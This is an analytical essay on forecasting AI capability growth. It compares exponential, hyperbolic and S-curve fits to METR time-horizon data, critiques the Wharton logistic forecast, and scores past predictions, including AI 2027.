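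The two Bayesian analyses therefore disagree by a factor of about 20 on how long a task current AI systems can complete reliably. This disagreement affects distant forecasts less than the choice of growth curve does. In the reanalysis, switching from typical tasks to random ones delays the predicted date of a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve and 10 months on the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve delays it by 34 months.

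### Averaging the dates

Suppose a forecaster gives the linear and quadratic curves equal weight and treats each curve's date for the 125-year horizon as normally distributed, which is only approximate because the quadratic's interval is lopsided. Dividing the width of each 95% interval by 3.92 gives a standard deviation of 7.1 months for the linear curve and 11.2 for the quadratic. The variance within the curves is the average of the squared standard deviations, about 89. The mean dates are 31 months apart, so each lies 15.5 months from their average, and the variance between the curves is 15.5², or 240.

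| Horizon | Gap between mean dates | Variance within curves | Variance between curves | Share from the choice of curve | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 18 | 25 | 58% | 6.6 months |
| 125 years | 31 months | 89 | 240 | 73% | 18 months |

If new data removed all uncertainty about the parameters but left the two mean dates and the weights unchanged, the standard deviation for the 125-year date would fall only from 18 months to 15.5. The average date, in the spring of 2031, is also a poor summary because it falls before the linear curve's 95% interval begins. A forecaster should report the two dates separately, or give the probability of reaching the horizon by particular years.

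Adding the saturating curve also limits the chance of ever reaching a 125-year horizon. If the three curves have equal weight, that chance can't be much above two thirds. The average arrival date is no longer finite, because the saturating curve almost never reaches that horizon. The median date moves from July 2031 to about July 2032, and there would be no median date if the saturating curve had more than half the weight. Since the reanalysis found that all the curves fit about equally well, the weights come almost entirely from the forecaster's prior.

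All these ranges are probably too narrow. The post's author treated the human times as exact and expected the ranges to widen once someone modelled the errors in those times. The author also let AI coding assistants choose the priors and didn't check how much the dates depended on that choice.

### Forecasts six months ahead

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a test that comes closer to real forecasting. It compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark that gives AI systems five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

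The simplest of the eight candidate models was a single straight line. Another was a line that could have a break at whatever point best fit the data. Five were accelerating curves, ranging from a line that steepens very gradually to a hyperbola. The last had one line for reasoning systems and another for all other systems.

The researchers used leave-future-out validation, with January 2024 as the first cutoff for METR's horizons. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on errors in the six months after each cutoff. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that frequent releases didn't make progress look faster than it was, and their main conclusions held each time.

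Fitting separate lines to reasoning systems and other systems gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch attributes the change to several developments within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

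A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their systems for such a restricted setting, but notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning systems, too little for a strong test. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easier to apply, so the speed-up may be smaller on other kinds of work.

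This is better evidence for a break in 2024 than a good fit to past data would be. It is much weaker evidence about the next five years, because rival curves hardly differ over six months. In the earlier acceleration example, the two curves are only 0.025 doublings apart after half a year, which is too small a gap to detect when measurements are typically off by half a doubling. A curve can therefore give the best six-month forecast because its current level and pace are about right, even if its long-run shape is wrong.

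The test also has few independent trials. Only four separate six-month periods fit between January 2024 and the report's publication in April 2026, and the arrival of reasoning systems affects most of them. Any curve that can steepen will beat a fixed line in such a sample, but it is unknown whether it would also do well after the next change of training method.

The candidate growth models were also chosen partly with hindsight. Each fit used only data from before its cutoff, but Epoch decided to separate reasoning systems from the rest after seeing how much better they performed. In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, a forecaster would have had no reasoning systems to fit, and extending the trend for ordinary systems would have missed the speed-up. Today's trend for reasoning systems could fail in the same way if another kind of system replaces them.

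Epoch's best candidate also weakens the case for superexponential growth. Two straight lines mean that the time horizon grows exponentially at one rate and then at a faster one, with no further acceleration.

### The case for a hyperbola

Some analysts have claimed more than a speed-up. The author of *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a LessWrong post from after GPT-5's release, fitted METR's 50% horizons with

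h = A/(T − t)^q

where T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite and q controls how abruptly it does so. The standard hyperbola, with q = 1, had a third of the exponential's mean squared error and put the singularity in November 2025. Each increase of q by one postponed the date by about six months, to May 2026 for q = 2 and December 2027 for q = 5. The author had to use outside arguments to limit q, because the fit kept improving as q rose.

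A reader, gjm, found that the comparison was unfair. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then measured both errors in the original units. Fitting logarithms weights equal percentage errors equally, so the curve can miss the largest horizons by many minutes, and those misses dominate the squared error. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The author checked the correction and accepted it in a note at the top of the post.

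A better argument for a hyperbola uses a different measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR uses the same 50% success threshold for tasks of any length, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. The post instead defines a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human testers. GPT-5's ordinary horizon was 2.3 hours at the time, but its human-relative horizon was 4.5 hours.

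To find this point, the author extends two straight lines. If the log-odds of success are α + β log₂ t for the AI system and αₕ + βₕ log₂ t for humans, the lines cross where

log₂ h = (αₕ − α)/(β − βₕ)

Both slopes are negative, and the human line falls more gently. As an AI system's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. This is a reason to expect a hyperbola, but it doesn't apply to METR's measure. For a 50% horizon to become infinite in the same way, AI systems' failure rate would have to stop rising with task length.

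The author scored the curves with Akaike's criterion and converted the scores into weights that add up to one. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola got a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the hyperbola got 0.45 and the exponential 0.55, so the criterion barely distinguished them. The author excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, judging their measurements unreliable, and warned that the weights depended heavily on the choice of systems.

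Claude Opus 4.5 then seemed to confirm the hyperbola. Its slope was −0.40, compared with −0.38 for humans and −0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI system. The human-relative horizon jumped from 440 minutes to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author cautioned against taking this number literally. Under the formula, the horizon is very sensitive to the gap between the slopes. If the gap had been twice as large, with everything else unchanged, the horizon in minutes would have been the square root of that number, about 670,000 minutes or 15 months.

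The result also depends on how good the human testers are. METR has warned that they had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so the author repeated the calculation with more reliable humans:

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Projected date when AI exceeds humans at every length | Human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | September 2026 | 444 billion minutes |
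| 50% | December 2026 | 35.9 minutes |
| 80% | April 2027 | none given |

If humans succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 falls slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 39.4 minutes, and the explosion disappears. The author points out that the projected date moves by only a few months, but that projection assumes a hyperbola. Extending the trend in the slopes directly puts the crossing around 2029, though the author considers this method less reliable because the slopes are noisy.

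An AI system could have an infinite horizon on this measure and still fail almost every month-long task. It would only have to do better than humans, and METR's human curve implies that they succeed at about 3% of such tasks. Nobody has tested humans or AI systems on METR tasks of that length. Ord argues more generally that time horizons can become infinite even if other measures of intelligence don't, which makes them a poor tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

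The ordinary horizon of Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave it a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a single new record isn't enough to show that growth has turned hyperbolic.

### Looking for "jolts"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a general test for superexponential growth. The first derivative of capability with respect to time is the speed of progress, and the second is the acceleration. Orban defines growth as superexponential when the third derivative is positive, meaning that the acceleration is increasing, and calls this a jolt.

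Orban's criterion for a jolt, a positive third derivative, is too broad. The plain exponential e^(kt) meets it, since its third derivative, k³e^(kt), is positive for any k > 0. So does t³, whose third derivative is 6, although its doubling time keeps getting longer. Orban acknowledges that a jolt doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times, but still uses this criterion.

He also defines a ratio, C‴C/(C′C″), that could do better. It doesn't depend on the unit of capability, and it takes different values for the three kinds of growth:

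| Curve | Third derivative | Doubling time | Orban's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | positive | grows | 1/3 |
| e^(kt) | positive | constant | 1 |
| 1/(T − t) | positive | shrinks | 3 |

For these curves, a ratio above 1 would be a more useful sign of superexponential growth than a positive third derivative. But the ratio would change if the same data were put on a logarithmic scale, and it is undefined for a straight-line trend, such as the one in ECI points.

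Orban tested a jolt detector only on simulated data. It found 95% of jolts with little noise and 85% with a lot, and raised false alarms in 5% and 15% of the cases without a jolt. If real AI data behaved like the noisiest simulations, a positive result would raise a forecaster's probability of a jolt from 20% to 59%. The paper offers a possible detection method but no evidence that AI progress is jolting. Orban says that confirming the hypothesis will require suitable long-run data.

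### What the data leave to the prior

Hardly anyone in these disputes denies that measured capabilities have grown quickly, and the growth extends beyond METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

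The faster pace since 2024 also has fairly broad support, from Epoch's tests on three measures and from the kink in METR's longer series. But changes in the benchmarks may explain part of the speedup, as Gregory Lewis argued, and WeirdML shows no sign of a speedup.

The recent speed-up's implications for the future are much less clear, because a kinked line, a steadily accelerating curve and an S-curve can all match it. For example, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's series.

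Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He says this scepticism doesn't apply to growth in which AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed that past data give little support for superexponential growth. His group relies mainly on conceptual arguments, such as the claim that ever longer projects need little new skill. Hilton, like titotal, doesn't find this convincing.

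In the reanalysis of METR's tasks, this disagreement shifts the average date for a 125-year horizon by about 14 months. The date is about June 2032 with 5% weight on the quadratic curve and 95% on the linear one, and spring 2031 with equal weights. Evidence about whether long projects need few new skills, such as results from month-long tasks that METR hasn't yet tried, would help in choosing the weights.

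## Can a plateau be recognised before it arrives?

In the reanalysis of METR's task results, a curve that flattens before the time horizon reaches a month fitted about as well as curves that never flatten. A forecaster would like to see the trend bend before any plateau. For the logistic, the most common S-curve, we can calculate how large that bend would be.

### How far the curve bends before halfway

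A logistic curve follows the equation

dh/dt = k(1 − h/L)h

where h is the time horizon, L is its ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While h is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As h approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

h = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which h is half of L. Long before that date, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential g = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

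h/g = 1/(1 + g/L) = 1 − h/L

The logistic curve falls short of its matching exponential by a fraction exactly equal to h/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. The shortfall is 5% when the curve reaches 5% of its ceiling and 50% at the inflection point.

Suppose the horizon can never exceed one working month, or 167 hours, and that it doubles every 131 days at first.

| Horizon | Shortfall from the exponential | Shortfall in doublings | Doubling time at that moment | Time to the inflection point |
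|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5% | 0.07 | 138 days | 18 months |
| 17 hours | 10% | 0.15 | 146 days | 14 months |
| 42 hours | 25% | 0.4 | 175 days | 7 months |
| 84 hours | 50% | 1 | 262 days | none |
| 125 hours | 75% | 2 | 524 days | 7 months past it |

METR's confidence interval for a single AI system's time horizon often extends by a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve falls that far below its early exponential trend only at the inflection point, when its proportional growth rate has already halved. Averaging over several systems would reveal the slowdown somewhat sooner. But the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can fit much of an early slowdown.

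The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. When the horizon is 12 hours, a ceiling of 240 hours implies a shortfall of 5%, and a ceiling of 2,400 hours a shortfall of 0.5%. The two curves differ by less than 0.07 doublings at that point, but the first levels off at six weeks of work and the second at more than a year.

### Ceilings that leave no trace

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace the bracket in the equation with a general damping function H(h), which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. One of their examples is

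H(h) = min(1, 2 − 2h/L)

With this function, growth is exactly exponential until the horizon reaches half its ceiling, and then the growth rate starts to fall. Below that level, a forecaster couldn't determine the ceiling even from infinitely many perfect measurements. Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve only because the forecaster has assumed a damping function that acts from the start.

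The paper builds on an earlier LessWrong post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, which plots five curves with the same starting value and initial slope. Four level off, at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, and the fifth grows forever.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two epidemics, but the case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. The early cases gave almost no information about the large group. AI forecasters may face a similar problem if systems first master tasks that a computer can check and then meet a different obstacle on tasks that need judgement.

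Sandberg and colleagues also fitted logistic curves repeatedly to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the epidemic reached its true inflection point, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling is. A forecaster who refits the curve every year could therefore predict every year that growth is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the estimated ceiling as a lower bound on the true one, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

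More measurements don't help much if they all come from the early part of the curve. Another simulation, in Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, drew noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as the points accumulated. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, reaching into the nearly straight middle of the curve, and became right only once the data began to level off. By comparison, METR's January 2026 series had 11 frontier systems.

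The real cases that Sandberg and colleagues describe fit this pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak. A paper from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, less than a tenth of the number recorded by September 2021. But Sandberg and colleagues selected these cases as examples of failure and didn't run hindcasts on a large set of real series, so the simulations and algebra can explain why S-curve forecasts fail but not how often they do.

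### The Wharton forecast

The best-known S-curve for AI is from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, in which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. They took this to mean that AI progress had already passed from the exponential part of the curve into the straight middle part, and that a plateau might follow soon.

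Ge and colleagues reasonably criticised METR's original paper for dismissing the S-curve in an appendix on the grounds that its inflection point lay far in the future. They showed that fitting the same kind of curve differently puts the inflection point in the past.

Ge and colleagues also offer a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They suggest that an AI system's horizon is roughly the product of the base system's ability, which comes from scaling up data and network size, and the improvement from training it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. Base ability grew quickly and then flattened, but reasoning training arrived in late 2024 and kept the horizon growing. When the gains from reasoning flatten too, growth will end unless researchers find something new of similar importance. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore predicting more breakthroughs. Ge and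 colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but see no guarantee that they will continue.

That last argument agrees with the history of computer hardware, where a long exponential was a chain of S-curves, and it doesn't depend on the curve fitting by Ge and colleagues. Their mathematical proof adds less. It shows that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each technology that matures stops contributing to it, but METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024, so growth sped up. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can reproduce this, because it assumes that reasoning adds nothing until developers start training systems to do it.

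### Why the errors are not comparable

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. At face value, the logistic curve did much better. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential.

But Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve to minimise this mean squared error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. With 15 systems and horizons measured in minutes, a single miss of one hour adds 240 to the error. Predicting three minutes for a system whose horizon is two seconds, a 90-fold mistake, adds less than 1. So the comparison depends almost entirely on the last few systems. The hyperbola that briefly seemed to beat METR's exponential had benefited from the same mismatch in fitting methods.

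This score means little for curves that weren't fitted to the horizons, as another result in the paper shows. Ge and colleagues also tried a version of their theory in which base ability and reasoning both grow exponentially. If the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, this version becomes METR's exponential, so fitting it to the horizons would give an error about as low as METR's or lower. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because they fitted it to the results on individual tasks instead.

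Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they didn't test them on new data. They wanted to offer a competing hypothesis and show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they repeat that they did not aim to make a rigorous forecast.

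### What happened next

Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They don't state the ceiling of their curve, but the inflection date limits it. A logistic curve at its inflection point has reached half its ceiling, so it can never double again. GPT-5 came out two months after their curve's inflection point, with a horizon of 2.3 hours in their data. If the curve passed exactly through GPT-5, its ceiling was below 4.6 hours. The reported error allows the curve to miss any one system by at most 20 minutes, which raises the limit to 5.3 hours, or 2.3 times GPT-5's horizon.

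The multiple is the better test, because METR has since changed its tasks and GPT-5's estimate has risen to 214 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives several lower estimates for Opus 4.6. The strongest system METR measured that spring was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| System and estimate | 50% time horizon | Multiple of GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
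| Opus 4.6, METR's main estimate | 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, about 30% lower to correct for errors in task lengths | 8.4 hours | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.6, up to 35% lower with other fitted curves | 7.8 hours | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6, unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | 2.0 |
| Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 4.5 |

METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is far above the Wharton curve's limit. The lower estimates are close to that limit, so in February a defender of the curve could still have blamed the measurements. That argument is hard to make for Mythos Preview. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable and gives only a minimum for this model, but even if that minimum is cut by 35%, it is still 2.9 times GPT-5's horizon. Getting it under the limit would take a cut of about half. METR couldn't rule out a correction that large for errors in task lengths, but its rough estimate of the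 correction was only about 30%.

There was a hint before the paper appeared, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days after the last system in the Wharton data. On METR's older tasks, the model's time horizon was about twice that of GPT-5, but the estimate was very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper end of the interval at 4.4 times the estimate, and the lower end was below GPT-5's horizon. This single measurement was compatible with both a plateau and continued exponential growth.

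These results refute the curve that had its inflection point in June 2025, but they are a weaker test of the two-part theory. In that theory, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, so the projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in November 2026. That counts against a plateau starting in July, although METR had changed its tasks again by November.

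The results also don't show that growth will continue. Someone could add Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to the data, refit the logistic curve and get a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. That curve might be right, but if the ceiling rises with each new record, the curve doesn't usefully predict where growth will stop.

### Forecasting the bend too early

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander made a mock hall of fame of S-curves that people saw too soon. He put the Wharton curve first and the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* second. By his account, which relies on charts by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra, the agency predicted in each edition that new installations would level off at about the latest year's figure, but they kept growing at the same rate. The agency bases its projections on assumptions about government policy,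 so part of the error may come from those assumptions rather than a belief in S-curves.

Third place went to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow down, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it was continuing in Colombia and Chile. Everyone knows that a birth rate can't fall below zero, but knowing this limit didn't help the UN predict when the decline would slow.

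Alexander picked these cases because they were embarrassing, so they don't show that early forecasts of a plateau are usually wrong. Someone with the opposite view could pick processor clock speeds and the airspeed record, where extending the exponential would have been wrong. Alexander's cases do show the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in their simulations, in which forecasters place the bend close to the present.

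In a LessWrong discussion, *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, one participant argues that a growth model with an eventual slowdown is better than one without, because everybody knows the slowdown will come. Another replies that this helps only if there is a principled reason to put the limit at a particular level or date. The first is right about forecasts for the distant future, where leaving out any ceiling leads to absurd numbers. The second is more persuasive about the next few years, since a ceiling of unknown height hardly changes the forecast, and a guessed one can make it badly wrong.

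### Evidence from outside the curve

In an epidemic, the ceiling can be estimated without waiting for the bend. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, infections stop spreading once a share of

1 − 1/R₀

of the population is immune. With R₀ = 3, that is two thirds. Early estimates of R₀ are uncertain and people change their behaviour, but the size of the population still caps the total. Once forecasters have a ceiling from a source like this, they can draw the plain exponential and judge how far the real curve will lag behind it. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that such forecasts become reliable when the curve passes a third of its ceiling. The rule is useless if the ceiling comes from the same fit, because then the fraction is a guess too.

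They also tested whether knowing the growth rate in advance helps. From five noisy points, the last at 27% of the true ceiling of 1, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so the average would have been 1 even with no data.

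Time horizons have no limit comparable to the population size. A benchmark's maximum score is a limit of the test, not of the AI systems. METR's time horizons could also flatten because its test suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Researchers could test for this by adding harder tasks and seeing whether the strongest systems pull ahead again.

A slowdown in chip production or investment would probably be visible before it affected test results, but it would be more likely to slow progress than to cause a plateau, because capability would keep rising as long as compute did. Falling returns to compute are a more direct sign of a plateau. Researchers can look for them by testing models of different sizes trained the same way, as Whitfill and colleagues did with the Llama and Qwen families. Companies could run the same check on reinforcement learning, and would see the returns shrink before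 the public did.

The Wharton theory suggests another test, tracking its two components separately. Testers can run many AI systems with reasoning switched off and compare their scores with those of the full systems. If base ability flattens while the total keeps rising, all the growth depends on reasoning, and a forecaster can ask how much further that method can go. In the fitted curves, the inflection point for base ability came 18 months before the one for reasoning, so tracking them separately could give more warning than a chart of records. It wouldn't reveal whether researchers were about to find a third method. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field, and the best evidence on it is probably unpublished work inside AI companies.

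## How have forecasts from AI trends turned out?

The Wharton S-curve failed within months, when new AI systems exceeded its upper limit. Exponential forecasts made from the same measurements, and forecasts people made mainly by judgement, are now old enough to score.

### METR's exponential

In March 2025, METR extended a trend in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days). The best system in its data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released that February and had a horizon of about an hour. METR also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, so the table includes a doubling time of four months, which a forecaster might have chosen for that reason.

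| System | Forecast at 207 days per doubling | Forecast at four months per doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.9 hours | 10 hours | at least 16 hours |
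| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.4 hours | 24 hours | about a working week |

The last measurement comes from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR was right that the horizon would keep growing exponentially, but it underestimated the slope. By February 2026 the forecast was short by 1.9 doublings, and the seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Noise in the slope estimate doesn't explain the miss, because even a doubling time of 162 days, the low end of METR's January 2026 interval for the trend since 2019, gives a horizon of only 4.4 hours for Opus 4.6.

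Part of the gap arose because METR changed its task suite. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the older suite, 0.4 doublings above the forecast, but it is one doubling above the forecast on the newer suite. Still, even METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 7.2 hours, is more than twice the forecast.

Extending the steady gain in minutes since GPT-4 would have done worse still, forecasting about 1.5 hours for Opus 4.6. The four-month trend stayed within one doubling of every measurement except perhaps Mythos Preview's, for which METR gives only a minimum. The forecast depended more on which years of data were used than on anything the regression could estimate. In March 2025, a cautious statistician could reasonably have preferred six years of data, because the evidence for the four-month trend was a handful of systems released within about a year.

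### Hindcasts on benchmarks

Before METR published its trend, researchers had tested whether they could predict benchmark scores from earlier or smaller AI systems. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen (2024) fitted curves relating scores to training compute and extended them to systems trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. It was 18 points for individual tasks, because their ups and downs partly cancel in an average. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so these retrospective tests correspond to a fairly short forecast.

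In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences in benchmark scores among about a hundred publicly available systems. Using those factors and results from weaker systems only, they could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in many steps. A forecaster still needs to know how fast the factors will improve.

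Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added that step in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared how well six methods would have predicted the past results of 38 systems, then used one to forecast the performance of agents. This method predicts a system's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. In February 2025 they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. They had warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out the gains from letting systems reason for longer.

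A miss of 6 points after about a year is in line with Owen's hindcasts. But scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a high forecast can be, so small errors near the top of a benchmark are less impressive than those in the middle.

### Forecasts by judgement

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Results for the first year were mixed:

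| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The large error was on the benchmark where AI systems had started at only 6.9%. A curve fitted to scores that low would also have been unreliable. The jump in scores came mostly from Minerva, a Google system trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

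The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024, so the four-year forecast was already more than 40 points too low before it came due. In a second round, for June 2023, Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did well, while Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. People had learned from the first miss, but the second-round forecasts covered only a year.

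In a larger survey, the website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Many were early in AI careers, and most expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. Some starting scores jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 system in December 2024. Where the jump was large, the table gives the scores before and after it.

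| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
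| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. That is good calibration, but everyone was predicting the same five outcomes, so the intervals do not count as separate trials.

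Some respondents extended trends rather than relying on intuition alone. Epoch AI thinks the low predictions for Cybench came partly from people who didn't extend trends and reasoned only that the tasks were hard. For revenue, however, extending trends produced forecasts that were too low. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

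In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Its newer panel has also been too cautious. The median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes by May. At 131 days per doubling, growth would close that gap in about two and a half weeks. Even METR's old trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, would give about 7 hours by the end of December if started from the May value. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, the panel's median forecast was 14%,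 and an AI system has scored 33%.

Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls predicting the year's 50% time horizon in mid-January and finding the prediction clearly too low by early March. Some forecasts have also been too high. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and marks it as mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning system solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, which none did.

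### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* combined the two approaches by using extrapolated trends in a story based on judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters compare the story's numbers with reality and conclude that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027* made its worst benchmark forecast on SWE-bench Verified, predicting that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached only 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Compute grew mostly on schedule, although the graders doubt that any company did a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

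The forecast for the 80% time horizon can be graded against two curves. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the forecasters' calculation, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters prefer the first comparison, which is reasonable if the aim is to test their method. But readers in April 2025 saw only the second curve, and a forecast is easier to get right if it can be graded against either of two curves.

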